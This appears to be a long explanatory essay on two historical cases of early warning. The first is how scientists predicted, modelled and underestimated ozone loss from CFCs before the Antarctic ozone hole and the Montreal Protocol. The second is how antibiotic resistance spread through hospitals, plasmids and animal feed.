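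Researchers could find only one important process that removes CFCs from the atmosphere, and it occurs in the stratosphere. Oxygen and ozone absorb ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 175 to 220 nanometres before it can reach the ground, but some of it gets down to about 20 km. This light breaks chlorine atoms off CFC molecules, mostly at 25 to 35 km, where ozone is plentiful. So the process that removes CFCs also releases the chlorine that harms the ozone layer.

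A free chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide, ClO. The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own. An ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom have become two ordinary oxygen molecules, and the chlorine atom is ready to start again. Chemists call a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up a catalyst. The cycle stops for a while if the chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but hydroxyl can set the chlorine free again. It ends for good only when the chlorine sinks back into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. (Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had discovered the same cycle earlier in 1973, but their work was not yet in print.)

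Molina and Rowland also had to show that CFCs would release enough chlorine to matter. If industry kept producing CFCs at the 1972 rate, the gases would eventually break up as fast as factories released them. This would free about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above every square centimetre of the Earth. Natural processes supply 25 to 150 million molecules of nitric oxide per second over the same area, and nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle that helps to set its normal level. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does. Molina and Rowland could therefore conclude, without any observation of falling ozone, that industry was on course to add a catalyst comparable in scale to the main natural one.

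### A small loss at first and a large one later

If industry emits an amount P each year and a molecule lasts τ years on average, the amount in the air after t years of constant emissions is Pτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)). It rises quickly at first and then levels off at Pτ. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production, and Molina and Rowland calculated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. Dividing the lifetimes by five gives an eventual level 8 to 30 times the existing one, close to their own estimate of 10 to 30 times.

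Early forecasters of carbon dioxide went wrong by assuming constant emissions. The same assumption mattered much less for chlorofluorocarbons, because even constant emissions implied that the amount in the atmosphere would grow by about an order of magnitude. Emissions were also growing fast. American production of these gases had risen by 8.7% a year from 1961 to 1971, a rate that doubles production about every eight years.

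Rowland and Molina (1975), in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, estimated that CFCs had so far destroyed about 1% of the ozone and would eventually destroy 15 to 20% if emissions continued at the same rate. They also explained that CFCs take years to mix upward to 25 or 30 km, so gas already released would do further damage after emissions stopped. If people stopped emitting CFCs only after observing a loss, the loss would still get worse for some time and remain significant for a century or more.

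Even in the early 1980s, scientists expected the world's total ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), by Bhartia and McPeters of NASA. A loss of 1% was far below the detection limit. Bhartia and McPeters add that natural variation was large and instruments drifted, so nobody expected to see such a change for a decade or longer. The case for acting in the 1970s therefore rested entirely on laboratory chemistry and a model.

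Rowland (1987) recalled that the first paper went almost unnoticed. That changed in September 1974, when the American Chemical Society held a press conference about the work. By late October, the US National Academy of Sciences had convened a panel to judge how urgent the problem was.

### Why the estimates kept changing

Over the following years the Academy repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued at roughly current rates. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the estimates as 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, with half of the loss to come within 30 years. According to a British government report that Jacobs also mentions, scientists understood ozone too poorly for such estimates to mean much.

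The later figures come from *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in a 1985 international assessment. The chapter includes an estimate by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate.

| Year | Source | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Rowland and Molina | 15–20% |
| 1976 | National Academy | 7.5% |
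| 1979 | National Academy | 16.5% |
| 1981 | WMO | 5–9% |
| 1984 | National Academy | 2–4% |
| 1985 | Johnston and colleagues | 5–9%, depending on the model |

Differences in assumed emissions explain little of the variation in predicted ozone loss. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeated one calculation almost every year, always with emissions at the 1974 rate. They predicted a loss of 14% when they ran it in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985.

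Johnston and colleagues traced most of the swings since 1977 to new measurements of reactions involving hydroxyl rather than those of chlorine itself. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so a model with more hydroxyl at around 25 km also has more active chlorine and loses more ozone. Whenever a laboratory revised its measurement of a reaction that makes or removes hydroxyl, the forecast of ozone loss from CFCs changed too. The calculated effect of nitrogen oxides from a proposed fleet of supersonic aircraft changed in the opposite direction, because hydroxyl turns nitrogen dioxide into inactive nitric acid. Johnston and colleagues called for measurements of hydroxyl at 20 to 30 km, which would have checked the models directly.

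The British sceptics were right that the figures were unreliable, but the figures could have been too low as well as too high. Between 1979 and 1984 the Academy cut its estimate by at least three-quarters, while ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring.

To measure the uncertainty, Stolarski and his colleague Anne Douglass ran a model 329 times, each time drawing the reaction rates at random from the ranges that laboratory measurements allowed. With 1985 emissions, the eventual ozone loss averaged 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so almost no loss and a loss of nearly 12% were both quite possible. They then kept only the runs that gave realistic amounts of nitrogen oxides and chlorine monoxide at 25 km. In a similar calculation with 1980 emissions, the 125 runs that passed had an average loss of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

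Comparing the runs with observations was sensible and appeared to cut the uncertainty by more than half. But every run used the same list of reactions, so the spread between runs did not include the error that any missing reactions would cause. Johnston and colleagues said that nobody could quantify the uncertainty from unknown chemistry.

### Chlorine against reactive nitrogen

Until about 1982, models predicted that ozone loss would be roughly proportional to the amount of chlorine. Cicerone, Walters and Liu (1983) used the latest reaction rates in *Nonlinear response of stratospheric ozone column to chlorine injections*. In their model, the first CFCs hardly affected total ozone, but each further addition did more damage than the one before.

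Chlorine and nitrogen oxides can stop each other from destroying ozone. Between 20 and 40 km, nitrogen oxides destroy more ozone than anything else does. Chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which does not destroy ozone. A little extra chlorine therefore destroys some ozone but also removes nitrogen dioxide that would have destroyed ozone, and the two effects partly cancel out. Ozone loss at high altitude also lets more ultraviolet light reach the air below, where it makes new ozone.

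As chlorine increases, it uses up the nitrogen dioxide that could trap it. Reactive nitrogen therefore acts roughly like a sink for active chlorine that is full once there is more chlorine than nitrogen.

Cicerone and colleagues considered two versions of their model the most credible. Chlorine nitrate forms four times as fast in one as in the other, because laboratory evidence allowed either rate. The table gives the change in total ozone, relative to a world without CFCs, at different chlorine levels in parts per billion (ppb).

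| Chlorine in the stratosphere | Chlorine nitrate forms fast | Chlorine nitrate forms slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 ppb (no CFCs) | 0 | 0 |
| About 2.5 ppb (the level in 1983) | +0.3% | −0.7% |
| About 5.4 ppb | −0.7% | −3.0% |
| About 9 ppb | −6.8% | −9.0% |

Suppose an analyst in 1983 had known exactly how much CFCs had changed ozone so far, and had extended that effect in a straight line to 9 ppb. In the slow version, the analyst would have predicted a loss of 3.9%, less than half the model's figure. In the fast version, the analyst would have predicted that CFCs would increase ozone by 1.5%.

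Cicerone and colleagues concluded from their model that, under a published forecast of emissions, ozone loss would stay below 1% until after 2000 but could then accelerate greatly. In the version with the rapid decline, ozone rose slowly until about 2010 before it began to fall. A stable or even improving ozone record would therefore have matched the theory's predictions for decades.

In 1984 Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy of Harvard University modeled how higher levels of chlorine would affect ozone. In their model, ozone fell steeply, perhaps by more than 15%, once chlorine passed about 12 ppb and began to outnumber reactive nitrogen. That was roughly five times the chlorine level at the time. If emissions grew by 3% a year, chlorine could reach 12 ppb around the middle of the 21st century.

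Researchers disagreed about how far to trust these thresholds. Herman and McQuillan (1985), in *Atmospheric chlorine and stratospheric ozone nonlinearities and trend detection*, found an almost proportional response from 1.2 to 10 ppb. They suggested that Cicerone's result came from the way his model averaged over day and night. None of the models in the 1985 assessment reproduced the flat response at low chlorine. Several did show the steep loss at high chlorine, but in newer models that included latitude as well as altitude, it occurred at higher chlorine levels, somewhere between 12 and 20 ppb.

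The amount of ozone that chlorine destroyed depended heavily on how much reactive nitrogen was in the air. Johnston and colleagues describe calculations from the chemical company DuPont in which 18 ppb of chlorine destroyed 4.5% of the ozone if there were 31 ppb of reactive nitrogen, but 45% if there were only 13 ppb. Chlorine could therefore do ten times as much damage wherever something removed reactive nitrogen from the air.

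### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in ozone above Halley Bay, their station on the Antarctic coast. Scientists measure total ozone in Dobson units, each equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at ground level, so a typical 300 units would make a layer of 3 mm. October ozone over Halley Bay fell from about 300 units in 1975 to less than 200 in 1984, according to *Reductions of Antarctic ozone due to synergistic interactions of chlorine and bromine* (McElroy, Salawitch and colleagues, 1986). The loss occurred only in the southern spring. Two years later Rowland described October losses as high as 50% over some 6 million square miles (15 million square kilometres), an area slightly larger than Antarctica.

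None of the models had predicted a loss as large as the one Farman's group observed. They predicted most of the destruction at about 40 km, where there is so little ozone that losing more than half of it hardly changes the total. One of the models in the 1985 assessment gave a loss of 2 to 3% of total ozone over the poles, about a tenth of the observed loss. The group's paper appeared too late for Johnston and colleagues to do more than note it "with great interest".

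Like Halley Bay, the Japanese station Syowa had unusually low ozone overhead. Shigeru Chubachi reported this at a conference in 1984, but few people took notice.

### What happened to the satellite data

NASA had been measuring ozone over Antarctica from space since 1970, so people asked why it had not found the hole first. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, corrects the usual explanation, which is that NASA's software threw away the low values as errors and nobody there knew about the hole until the British paper sent them back to the data. Schmidt had often told that story himself. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, give the fullest account.

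The Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scatters back into space. Software converted these measurements into ozone amounts by comparing them with 21 standard profiles of how ozone might vary with height. The profiles came from earlier measurements, and their ozone totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. When a reading fell well outside that range, the software marked it as unreliable but kept it.

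Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not see the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say the team noticed the large number of marked readings within hours and analysed them within days. The team first suspected the ageing satellite, but soon ruled that out. They then looked for a ground measurement, and the only current one available was from the American station at the South Pole. It showed about 300 units, a normal value and nearly twice what the satellite had found.

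The South Pole figure was wrong because someone there had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The correct British figures were not in the international archive that NASA used, so the NASA team waited for the next October's data from the South Pole, which agreed with the satellite. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary to a conference to be held in Prague the following August. Farman's group published in May 1985, and the first satellite map of the hole came three months later.

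Shanklin had also written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether its satellites could confirm a reading of around 200 units. His letter went to a centre that launched balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone passed it on to the satellite team. An answer would not have settled much, since the satellites had occasionally recorded values near 200 over Antarctica since 1970. The decline over many years was new and alarming, and only a long series of measurements could show it.

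Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team's work, and Farman remembered things differently. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said that the software had marked about 70% of that October's data and nobody had been looking. The December 1984 summary supports NASA on the main point, since the team wrote it five months before the British paper came out. Schmidt blames poor communication between groups of researchers more than excessive faith in software. The software did contribute, because its designers had based it on the range of ozone levels already observed, which made it least reliable when levels fell outside that range.

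### Why the models missed the hole

In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986), Solomon, Garcia and colleagues used balloon measurements to show that the loss of ozone was largely confined to heights of 10 to 20 km and to August through October. Reactions between gases could not explain this loss. The Antarctic stratosphere is so cold in winter that clouds form there, which is rare elsewhere in the stratosphere, and Solomon and colleagues proposed that the reactions needed to explain the loss took place on the cloud particles.

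At that height most chlorine is normally in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, neither of which attacks ozone. The two hardly react as gases. On the surface of a cloud particle they react quickly:

HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3

The chlorine gas, Cl2, escapes into the air and splits into chlorine atoms as soon as the Sun returns in spring. The reaction's other product, nitric acid (HNO3), stays in the particle. Large particles fall out of the stratosphere, removing nitrogen that would have trapped the chlorine again.

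The threshold calculations of 1983 and 1984 identified a real danger, that chlorine would exceed reactive nitrogen, but got the timing wrong because they were based on a fairly steady level of nitrogen. Over Antarctica, chlorine exceeded the available nitrogen when chlorine was still at only about 2.5 ppb, decades before the models predicted anything similar for the world as a whole.

One difficulty remained. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at 10 to 20 km when the Sun is low. Chemists soon found another cycle that does without them. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join, and sunlight breaks the pair into two chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule:

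ClO + ClO → Cl2O2

Cl2O2 + light → 2 Cl + O2

Each chlorine atom then reacts with an ozone molecule to form chlorine monoxide again, so two molecules of ozone become three of ordinary oxygen overall. The harm follows a square law because it depends on how often two chlorine monoxide molecules meet. By 1983, CFCs had slightly more than doubled the chlorine in the stratosphere, from about 1.2 to 2.5 ppb. If the share present as chlorine monoxide stayed the same, pairs would form more than four times as often. McElroy and colleagues proposed that bromine, which comes partly from the gases in some fire extinguishers, also combines with chlorine to speed up the loss.

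Other explanations were still credible in 1985. Some scientists thought ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others blamed the solar cycle. Research aircraft gathered the decisive evidence for chlorine in 1987. *Ozone Hole* (Crutzen, 2004) reproduces measurements from very cold winter air in which high chlorine monoxide coincides with rapid destruction of ozone.

Experts knew that the models left out reactions on particles. In 1974 Molina and Rowland warned that their calculation covered only gases and that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. In 1985 Johnston and colleagues listed the reaction between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, noting that it was very slow in gases but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment. They were thinking of droplets of sulphuric acid, not polar clouds, and left the reaction out because nobody had measured its rate in the stratosphere.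 Omitting a reaction for that reason is normal, but it meant the models assumed a rate of zero even though the laboratory evidence suggested the rate was higher.

A second uncertainty study, which the Livermore laboratory carried out for the same assessment, contained a further hint. Two of its 100 pairs of runs produced extremely large ozone losses, and the researchers removed them to avoid distorting the averages. Both had much less reactive nitrogen than anyone had measured. They were unrealistic for the atmosphere as a whole, but they resembled the air over Antarctica in spring, which also has too little reactive nitrogen to limit the destruction of ozone by chlorine.

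Farman thought the deeper problem was that the specialists knew little of each other's work. In the same interview, he said the theoretical chemists had no idea what the real Antarctic atmosphere was like, and he included himself among those to blame for failing to look there.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments had begun to plan limits on CFCs before anyone knew of the ozone hole. They agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Rowland wrote that month that scientists were still investigating the precise chemistry of the Antarctic ozone loss. Bhartia and McPeters doubt that the hole directly influenced the signing, but they are sure it helped persuade the public and politicians to accept the cuts.

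The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which was not enough. According to the 1985 assessment, emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually raise chlorine to about 8 ppb, with 6.7 ppb coming from CFCs. By the formula for constant emissions, halving CFC emissions would still leave a total of about 4.7 ppb, nearly twice the level at which the hole had appeared. Governments soon strengthened the agreement, and industrial countries had almost entirely stopped producing CFCs by 1996.

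By then some of the gases had already peaked in the atmosphere, but Rowland (1996), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, expected large losses every Antarctic spring until the middle of the 21st century because the gases last so long. The Livermore model gave lifetimes of 75 years for CFC-11 and 137 years for CFC-12, so half of the CFC-11 would remain 52 years after emissions ended, and half of the CFC-12 would remain after 95 years. Modern estimates are somewhat shorter.

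The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep to the protocol, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic, and around 2066 over Antarctica. The Antarctic date is about seventy years after industrial countries stopped making CFCs.

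## Antibiotic resistance: a harm seen in the laboratory before mass use

An antibiotic is a drug that kills bacteria or stops them from multiplying. Bacteria are resistant if they can survive a dose that would normally stop them, for example by breaking the drug down or pumping it out of the cell. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, discovered penicillin in 1928 in a mould that had contaminated one of his culture plates. A team at Oxford turned it into a usable drug, and by 1944 American factories were making enough to treat armies.

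When the Oxford team gave penicillin to its first patients in 1941, chemists already knew of an enzyme that destroys the drug. Researchers could therefore observe the harm in a laboratory dish, unlike those who studied carbon dioxide or CFCs. They still misjudged how resistance would spread, mainly because they thought of it as occurring in one kind of bacterium in one patient.

### Resistance in the laboratory

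Drug resistance was known long before penicillin. Between 1907 and 1909 the German bacteriologist Paul Ehrlich saw it in the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, after repeatedly exposing them to weak doses of arsenic compounds. Sulfonamides, synthetic drugs from the 1930s, were failing in some gonorrhoea patients at a Baltimore hospital by 1937. By 1944 they failed in more than 30% of cases (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, *The Silent Pandemic*, 2026).

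In 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, two biochemists on the Oxford team, mixed penicillin with an extract of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, and kept it at body temperature for three hours. The penicillin completely lost its ability to stop bacteria growing, while a control sample without the extract stayed at full strength. An enzyme in the extract, penicillinase, had broken the drug down. Doctors did not plan to use penicillin against *E. coli*, so this was only evidence that a defence existed. Two years later Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon in Boston found resistant strains of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a frequent cause of wound infections, in hospital patients. They also made staphylococci resistant in the laboratory by growing them for many generations in weak penicillin.

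It was still unclear whether exposure to an antibiotic or virus makes a few bacteria resistant, or whether a few are resistant beforehand. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, settled the question for *E. coli* exposed to a virus. They started many separate cultures from at most a few hundred cells each, let each culture grow to hundreds of millions, spread the bacteria on plates covered with the virus, and counted the survivors.

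If contact with the virus caused the resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving, and the number of survivors in each culture would differ only by ordinary random scatter. If resistance came from mutations while the cultures were growing, a culture with an early mutation would contain many resistant descendants, while most others would have few or none. In one of Luria and Delbrück's experiments, 29 of 87 cultures had no survivors, 17 had exactly one and four had more than 200. The average was 28.6 and the variance, a measure of scatter, was 6,431. If contact had caused the resistance, the variance would have been about equal to the average.

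The share of cultures without survivors also gave the mutation rate. If a culture undergoes m mutations on average, the chance that it has none is e^(−m). That share was one third, so m was 1.1. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, so the rate was roughly one mutation per 200 million bacteria. A second method, based on the average number of survivors, gave about one in 40 million, so one in 100 million is a fair round figure.

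Later experiments showed that penicillin resistance arises in the same way, according to *Fighting microbial drug resistance* (Perron, Inglis and colleagues, 2015). Any large population of bacteria therefore probably contains a few resistant cells before treatment, so an antibiotic doesn't have to create resistance. It removes the resistant cells' competitors.

### Fleming's warning

In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) warned against taking too little of the drug: "If you use penicillin, use enough." Overdose was not a worry, because penicillin is hardly poisonous. But it was easy to make bacteria resistant in the laboratory with doses too weak to kill them, and Fleming said the same had occasionally happened in the body. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little and infects his wife with the resistant bacteria that result. She gets pneumonia,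 the treatment fails and she dies.

Fleming's warning rested on several forecasts, which Harlan Stewart examined for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) finds that Fleming correctly expected penicillin to become plentiful, to become available by mouth (as it did in 1951) and to be widely misused. None of these forecasts was especially hard for someone who followed the research. One physician got the forecast about oral penicillin wrong, writing in 1944 that the drug was too difficult to administer for patients to treat themselves, and so was less likely to breed resistance.

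Stewart also finds that the warning had some effect on policy. The British government consulted Fleming and three other scientists before Parliament restricted sales in the Penicillin Act of 1947. The public took less notice, and manufacturers put penicillin into lozenges, toothpaste and lipstick.

Stewart concludes that Fleming and his colleagues gave at least 20 years' warning, because resistance became an urgent and widespread problem only in the late 1960s. That date is reasonable for the wider population, but resistance was a problem in hospitals within months of the lecture.

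### Resistant staphylococci in hospitals

Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, tested staphylococci from patients there. She found very few penicillin-resistant strains from before 1944. Between April 1946 and June 1947, the resistant share rose from 12.5% to 38%, and in 1948 she reported 59%. The review *Extended-spectrum beta-lactamases* puts the resistant share at 14% in 1946 and 80% in 1953.

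At 12.5% there was one resistant strain for every seven sensitive ones, and at 38% there was one for every 1.6. The ratio of resistant to sensitive strains rose more than fourfold in about 14 months, doubling roughly every seven months. If it had always risen at that speed, only about one strain in a thousand would have been resistant in the spring of 1942, and a hospital that tested a hundred samples would probably have found none.

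Barber linked the increase to a small number of resistant strains spreading inside the hospital. Patients taking too little penicillin could hardly have caused it, since doctors and nurses injected most of the drug at the time. At St Thomas' Hospital, where she worked next, she found that nurses began carrying resistant bacteria in their noses soon after they started work on the wards. Penicillin killed the sensitive staphylococci, and the resistant ones spread from person to person.

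If heavy use and close contact were the main causes, resistance should have been more common in hospitals than outside them. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Barking*, a town east of London, allows the comparison for 1959.

| Share of staphylococci resistant to | 213 strains from hospital inpatients | 68 strains from outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Streptomycin | 41.3% | 7.3% |
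| Tetracycline | 39.8% | 8.8% |

The outpatient sample is small, and some of those people may have picked up their bacteria in hospital. But the gap is large for all three drugs and widest for streptomycin and tetracycline.

Fleming was right that weak doses matter, though they reached bacteria by routes he had not mentioned. *Hospital Cross-Infection*, a talk from around the end of the 1950s, cites a finding that filling syringes left traces of penicillin in hospital air, which might favour resistant strains. The speaker thought that more sensible prescribing would not be enough, but that the staphylococcal problem would be solved if chemists could make a penicillin that penicillinase could not break down. Chemists did so with methicillin, which came into use in 1960, but doctors reported resistance to it in 1961.

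Barber tried to change how hospitals used the drugs. Back at Hammersmith, she ran trials of what MRC LMS's *Mary Barber* calls "restricted antibiotics" and pressed for strict hygiene on the wards. Orsini and colleagues describe her policies as extremely effective against resistant staphylococci in the hospital, though few other hospitals copied them. The reported success supports the view that antibiotic use and cross-infection were driving the increase.

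Most doctors expected the drug industry to stay ahead of resistance. Zimmer (2016) recounts that companies advertised each new antibiotic as the answer to resistance against the last one, and that critics such as the British physician Lindsey Batten, who warned in 1954 that medicine might run out of antibiotics, had little influence. The supply of new drugs kept hiding the harm. That supply began to slow in the late 1960s, by which time more than 80% of *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin both inside and outside hospitals.

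### The arithmetic of two drugs

Luria and Delbrück's mutation rate suggests that giving two drugs at once could also defeat resistance. Suppose one division in 100 million (10^8) produces a bacterium resistant to the first drug, and the rate for the second drug is the same. A serious infection might contain 10 billion (10^10) bacteria, which took about 10 billion divisions to produce. About 10^10 × 10^−8 = 100 of them would be resistant to the first drug. Used alone, that drug could kill all the others and leave these to multiply.

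If the two kinds of mutation are independent, the chance that a given bacterium has both is 10^−8 × 10^−8 = 10^−16. The chance that the infection contains at least one such bacterium is about 10^10 × 10^−16, or one in a million. (Mutants also multiply, which raises both results, but the chance of a double mutant stays below one in 10,000.) The second drug would almost certainly kill any bacterium that survives the first.

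Combining two drugs protects a single patient better than it protects a population. If doctors treat 100 million such infections, they should expect about 100 double mutants. A third drug would make resistance unlikely even at that scale, because the chance of a triple mutant is 10^−14 per infection, or one in a million over all 100 million infections.

Drug companies in the 1950s sold pills that combined antibiotics, claiming that the drugs killed bacteria more effectively together. The calculation is sound for bacteria that become resistant only by mutation. Doctors still treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason, and it works because the tuberculosis bacterium hardly ever takes up genes from other bacteria, while many other species do so all the time.

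### Resistance that bacteria pass on

After the Second World War, Japanese doctors treated dysentery, a severe gut infection, with sulfonamides. By 1952 only about 20% of samples of *Shigella*, the bacterium responsible, were still sensitive to these drugs, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Antibiotics and Antimicrobial Resistance in the Aquaculture Sector*. From 1957 laboratories found strains that resisted several drugs at once, and more of them every year. Some patients had bacteria resistant to drugs they had never taken.

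*Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* (Landecker, 2015) describes how Japanese researchers showed in 1959 that a multiply resistant *Shigella* could not have acquired its resistances through four separate mutations. By the arithmetic above, four independent mutations have a chance of 10^−32 per bacterium, or 10^−22 per infection. Even a billion infections would almost certainly not produce one such strain, yet laboratories were finding them regularly.

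The researchers had discovered that bacteria can acquire resistance to several drugs from one another in a single step. They called the transferred element an R factor, for resistance. It is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the bacterium's main chromosome. One bacterium can copy it into another, even one of a different species. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg had already studied such transfers in the 1950s, but most researchers treated them as a topic for molecular biology and did not connect them with failing drugs.

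The probability that a bacterium resists both drugs is the probability that it resists the first, multiplied by the probability that it resists the second given that it resists the first. In the argument for combinations, this second probability is 10^−8, but it is 1 for a bacterium that has just received a plasmid with both resistance genes. If one bacterium in 100 million receives such a plasmid, an infection of 10 billion bacteria would contain about 100 that resist both drugs, whereas the calculation that assumes independence gives an expected number of one millionth. That calculation is too low by eight orders of magnitude, and the error grows with every drug added.

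Shared plasmids also mean that using one drug favours resistance to the others. Landecker gives the example of American honeybees, which beekeepers treated for decades with tetracycline-type drugs. Their gut bacteria resist both tetracycline and ampicillin, a form of penicillin that beekeepers do not use. Researchers did not find these resistances in bees from Europe, where beekeepers do not use antibiotics.

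The danger became obvious in 1969, when resistant dysentery spread through Central America, made hundreds of thousands of people ill and killed thousands. Researchers later found that the plasmids in such outbreaks carried resistance both to the drugs in heaviest use and to older ones. In Mexico, resistance to the sulfonamides of the 1940s was the most common, followed by resistance to penicillin, chloramphenicol and tetracycline, which matched the order in which the drugs had gone on sale there. The plasmids had collected new resistance genes over the years and kept the old ones.

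### Antibiotics in animal feed and the Swann report

In the late 1940s scientists at the American company Lederle discovered by accident that waste from antibiotic production made farm animals grow faster. The United States licensed feed containing antibiotics in 1951. When the British Parliament debated the practice in 1953, members knew about resistance, and one asked whether "we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs", but Parliament allowed it. Farmers were now continuously giving whole herds the kind of weak dose that Fleming had warned about.

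In 1969 a British government committee under the biologist Michael Swann reported that antibiotics in feed were contributing to resistance. It recommended that farmers should no longer be free to promote growth with drugs that doctors needed for people. The government accepted this, and from 1971 farmers needed a vet's prescription to put penicillin or tetracycline in feed. Stewart counts 16 years between Parliament's decision and its partial reversal, and thinks this was fast enough to avoid the worst outcome because the problem grew slowly.

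The reform left large gaps, because vets could still prescribe the same drugs to prevent disease in healthy animals and farmers could still use other antibiotics to promote growth. The American regulator proposed similar limits in 1977, but Congress held them up, and the United States did not stop using medically important antibiotics for growth until 2017. The European Union banned all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. *Isolationism won't help us curb antibiotic resistance* (Kirchhelle, 2018) describes a further European ban, due in 2022, on preventive treatment of groups of farm animals.

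Nobody knows exactly how much farms contribute to resistant infections in people. Perron and colleagues describe three routes. Resistant bacteria from animals may infect people directly, may evolve the ability to do so, or may pass their resistance genes to bacteria that already infect people. The last route is especially hard to measure because the gene may reach people in a different bacterial species from the one that carried it on the farm. The Swann committee was right about the direction of the effect, but no one could measure its size at the time, and researchers still can't with any precision.

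### The hope that resistance would fade

Early researchers noticed that most resistant bacteria grow more slowly than sensitive ones. Resistance mutations often work by altering something the cell needs, such as the machinery that builds its proteins. Biologists call the resulting disadvantage a fitness cost. If resistance always had one, doctors could stop using a drug until sensitive bacteria outgrew the resistant ones, and then use it again. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka found that resistant bacteria could even become sensitive again after contact with sensitive strains. The claim that all staphylococci would soon resist penicillin, she wrote, "must be reconsidered".

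Later experiments confirmed that resistance usually puts bacteria at a disadvantage when no antibiotic is present. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) combined measurements of 179 single mutations from experiments in which resistant and sensitive bacteria competed without any antibiotic. The resistant bacteria had an average fitness of 0.88, where 1 means no disadvantage, though some mutations caused little or no disadvantage. *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance* (Vogwill and MacLean, 2014) used 77 papers and included plasmids. Average fitness was 0.79 for mutations but 0.91 for plasmids, even though most of the plasmids gave resistance to several drugs. Plasmids that gave resistance to only one drug caused no measurable disadvantage on average.

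A fitness of 0.79 means that resistant bacteria double 0.79 times for each doubling of the sensitive ones. After n doublings of the sensitive bacteria, the ratio of resistant to sensitive has been multiplied by 2^(−0.21n), so it falls a thousandfold in about 48 doublings. At a fitness of 0.91, this takes about 111 doublings. Even if bacteria divided only once a day, resistance of either kind should nearly vanish within four months of the last dose.

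In practice, according to Melnyk and colleagues, cutting the use of a drug often makes resistance less common but rarely eliminates it, and in some studies resistance stayed level or rose. They give three possible reasons. Some resistance mutations do not harm the bacterium. A second mutation may undo the harm caused by the first while leaving the resistance in place. A resistance gene may also sit next to another gene that the bacterium still needs, such as one for resistance to a drug that doctors are still using. This last explanation fits plasmids especially well.

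The averages are less certain than they look. Many experiments measure only how fast a strain grows by itself. Vogwill and MacLean found that this agrees well with the results of direct competition, with a correlation of 0.76 in 55 strains, but Melnyk and colleagues found practically no correlation in 35 mutations. Both groups measured bacteria in the laboratory, mostly soon after they had become resistant, before further mutations had time to reduce the disadvantage that resistance brings. It was reasonable to hope that this disadvantage would make resistance fade, but evolution could weaken it.

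### How industrial volume changed bacteria

American factories made about 270 pounds of penicillin a month in 1945. By the 2000s the United States was producing 50 million pounds of antibiotics a year, a figure Landecker describes as approximate. On those numbers, production rose about 15,000-fold, slightly more than four orders of magnitude.

Landecker argues that the industrial volume of antibiotics changed the biology of bacteria. Besides acting on the infection, each dose kills sensitive bacteria among the harmless ones in the patient's gut and on the skin. Part of the dose also passes into sewage, where low concentrations continue to favour resistance. When one member of a household takes antibiotics long-term, as for acne, resistant bacteria become more common on the other members' skin.

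Old samples let researchers compare bacteria from before and after this growth. Resistance genes are ancient, and researchers have found them in DNA from 30,000-year-old frozen ground in the Yukon. Bacteria in medical samples from the early 20th century had as many plasmids as bacteria do today, but very few of those plasmids carried resistance genes. Mass use of antibiotics made such genes common on plasmids. One strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a soil bacterium that became a serious problem in military hospitals, picked up 45 resistance genes from several other species in a single transfer.

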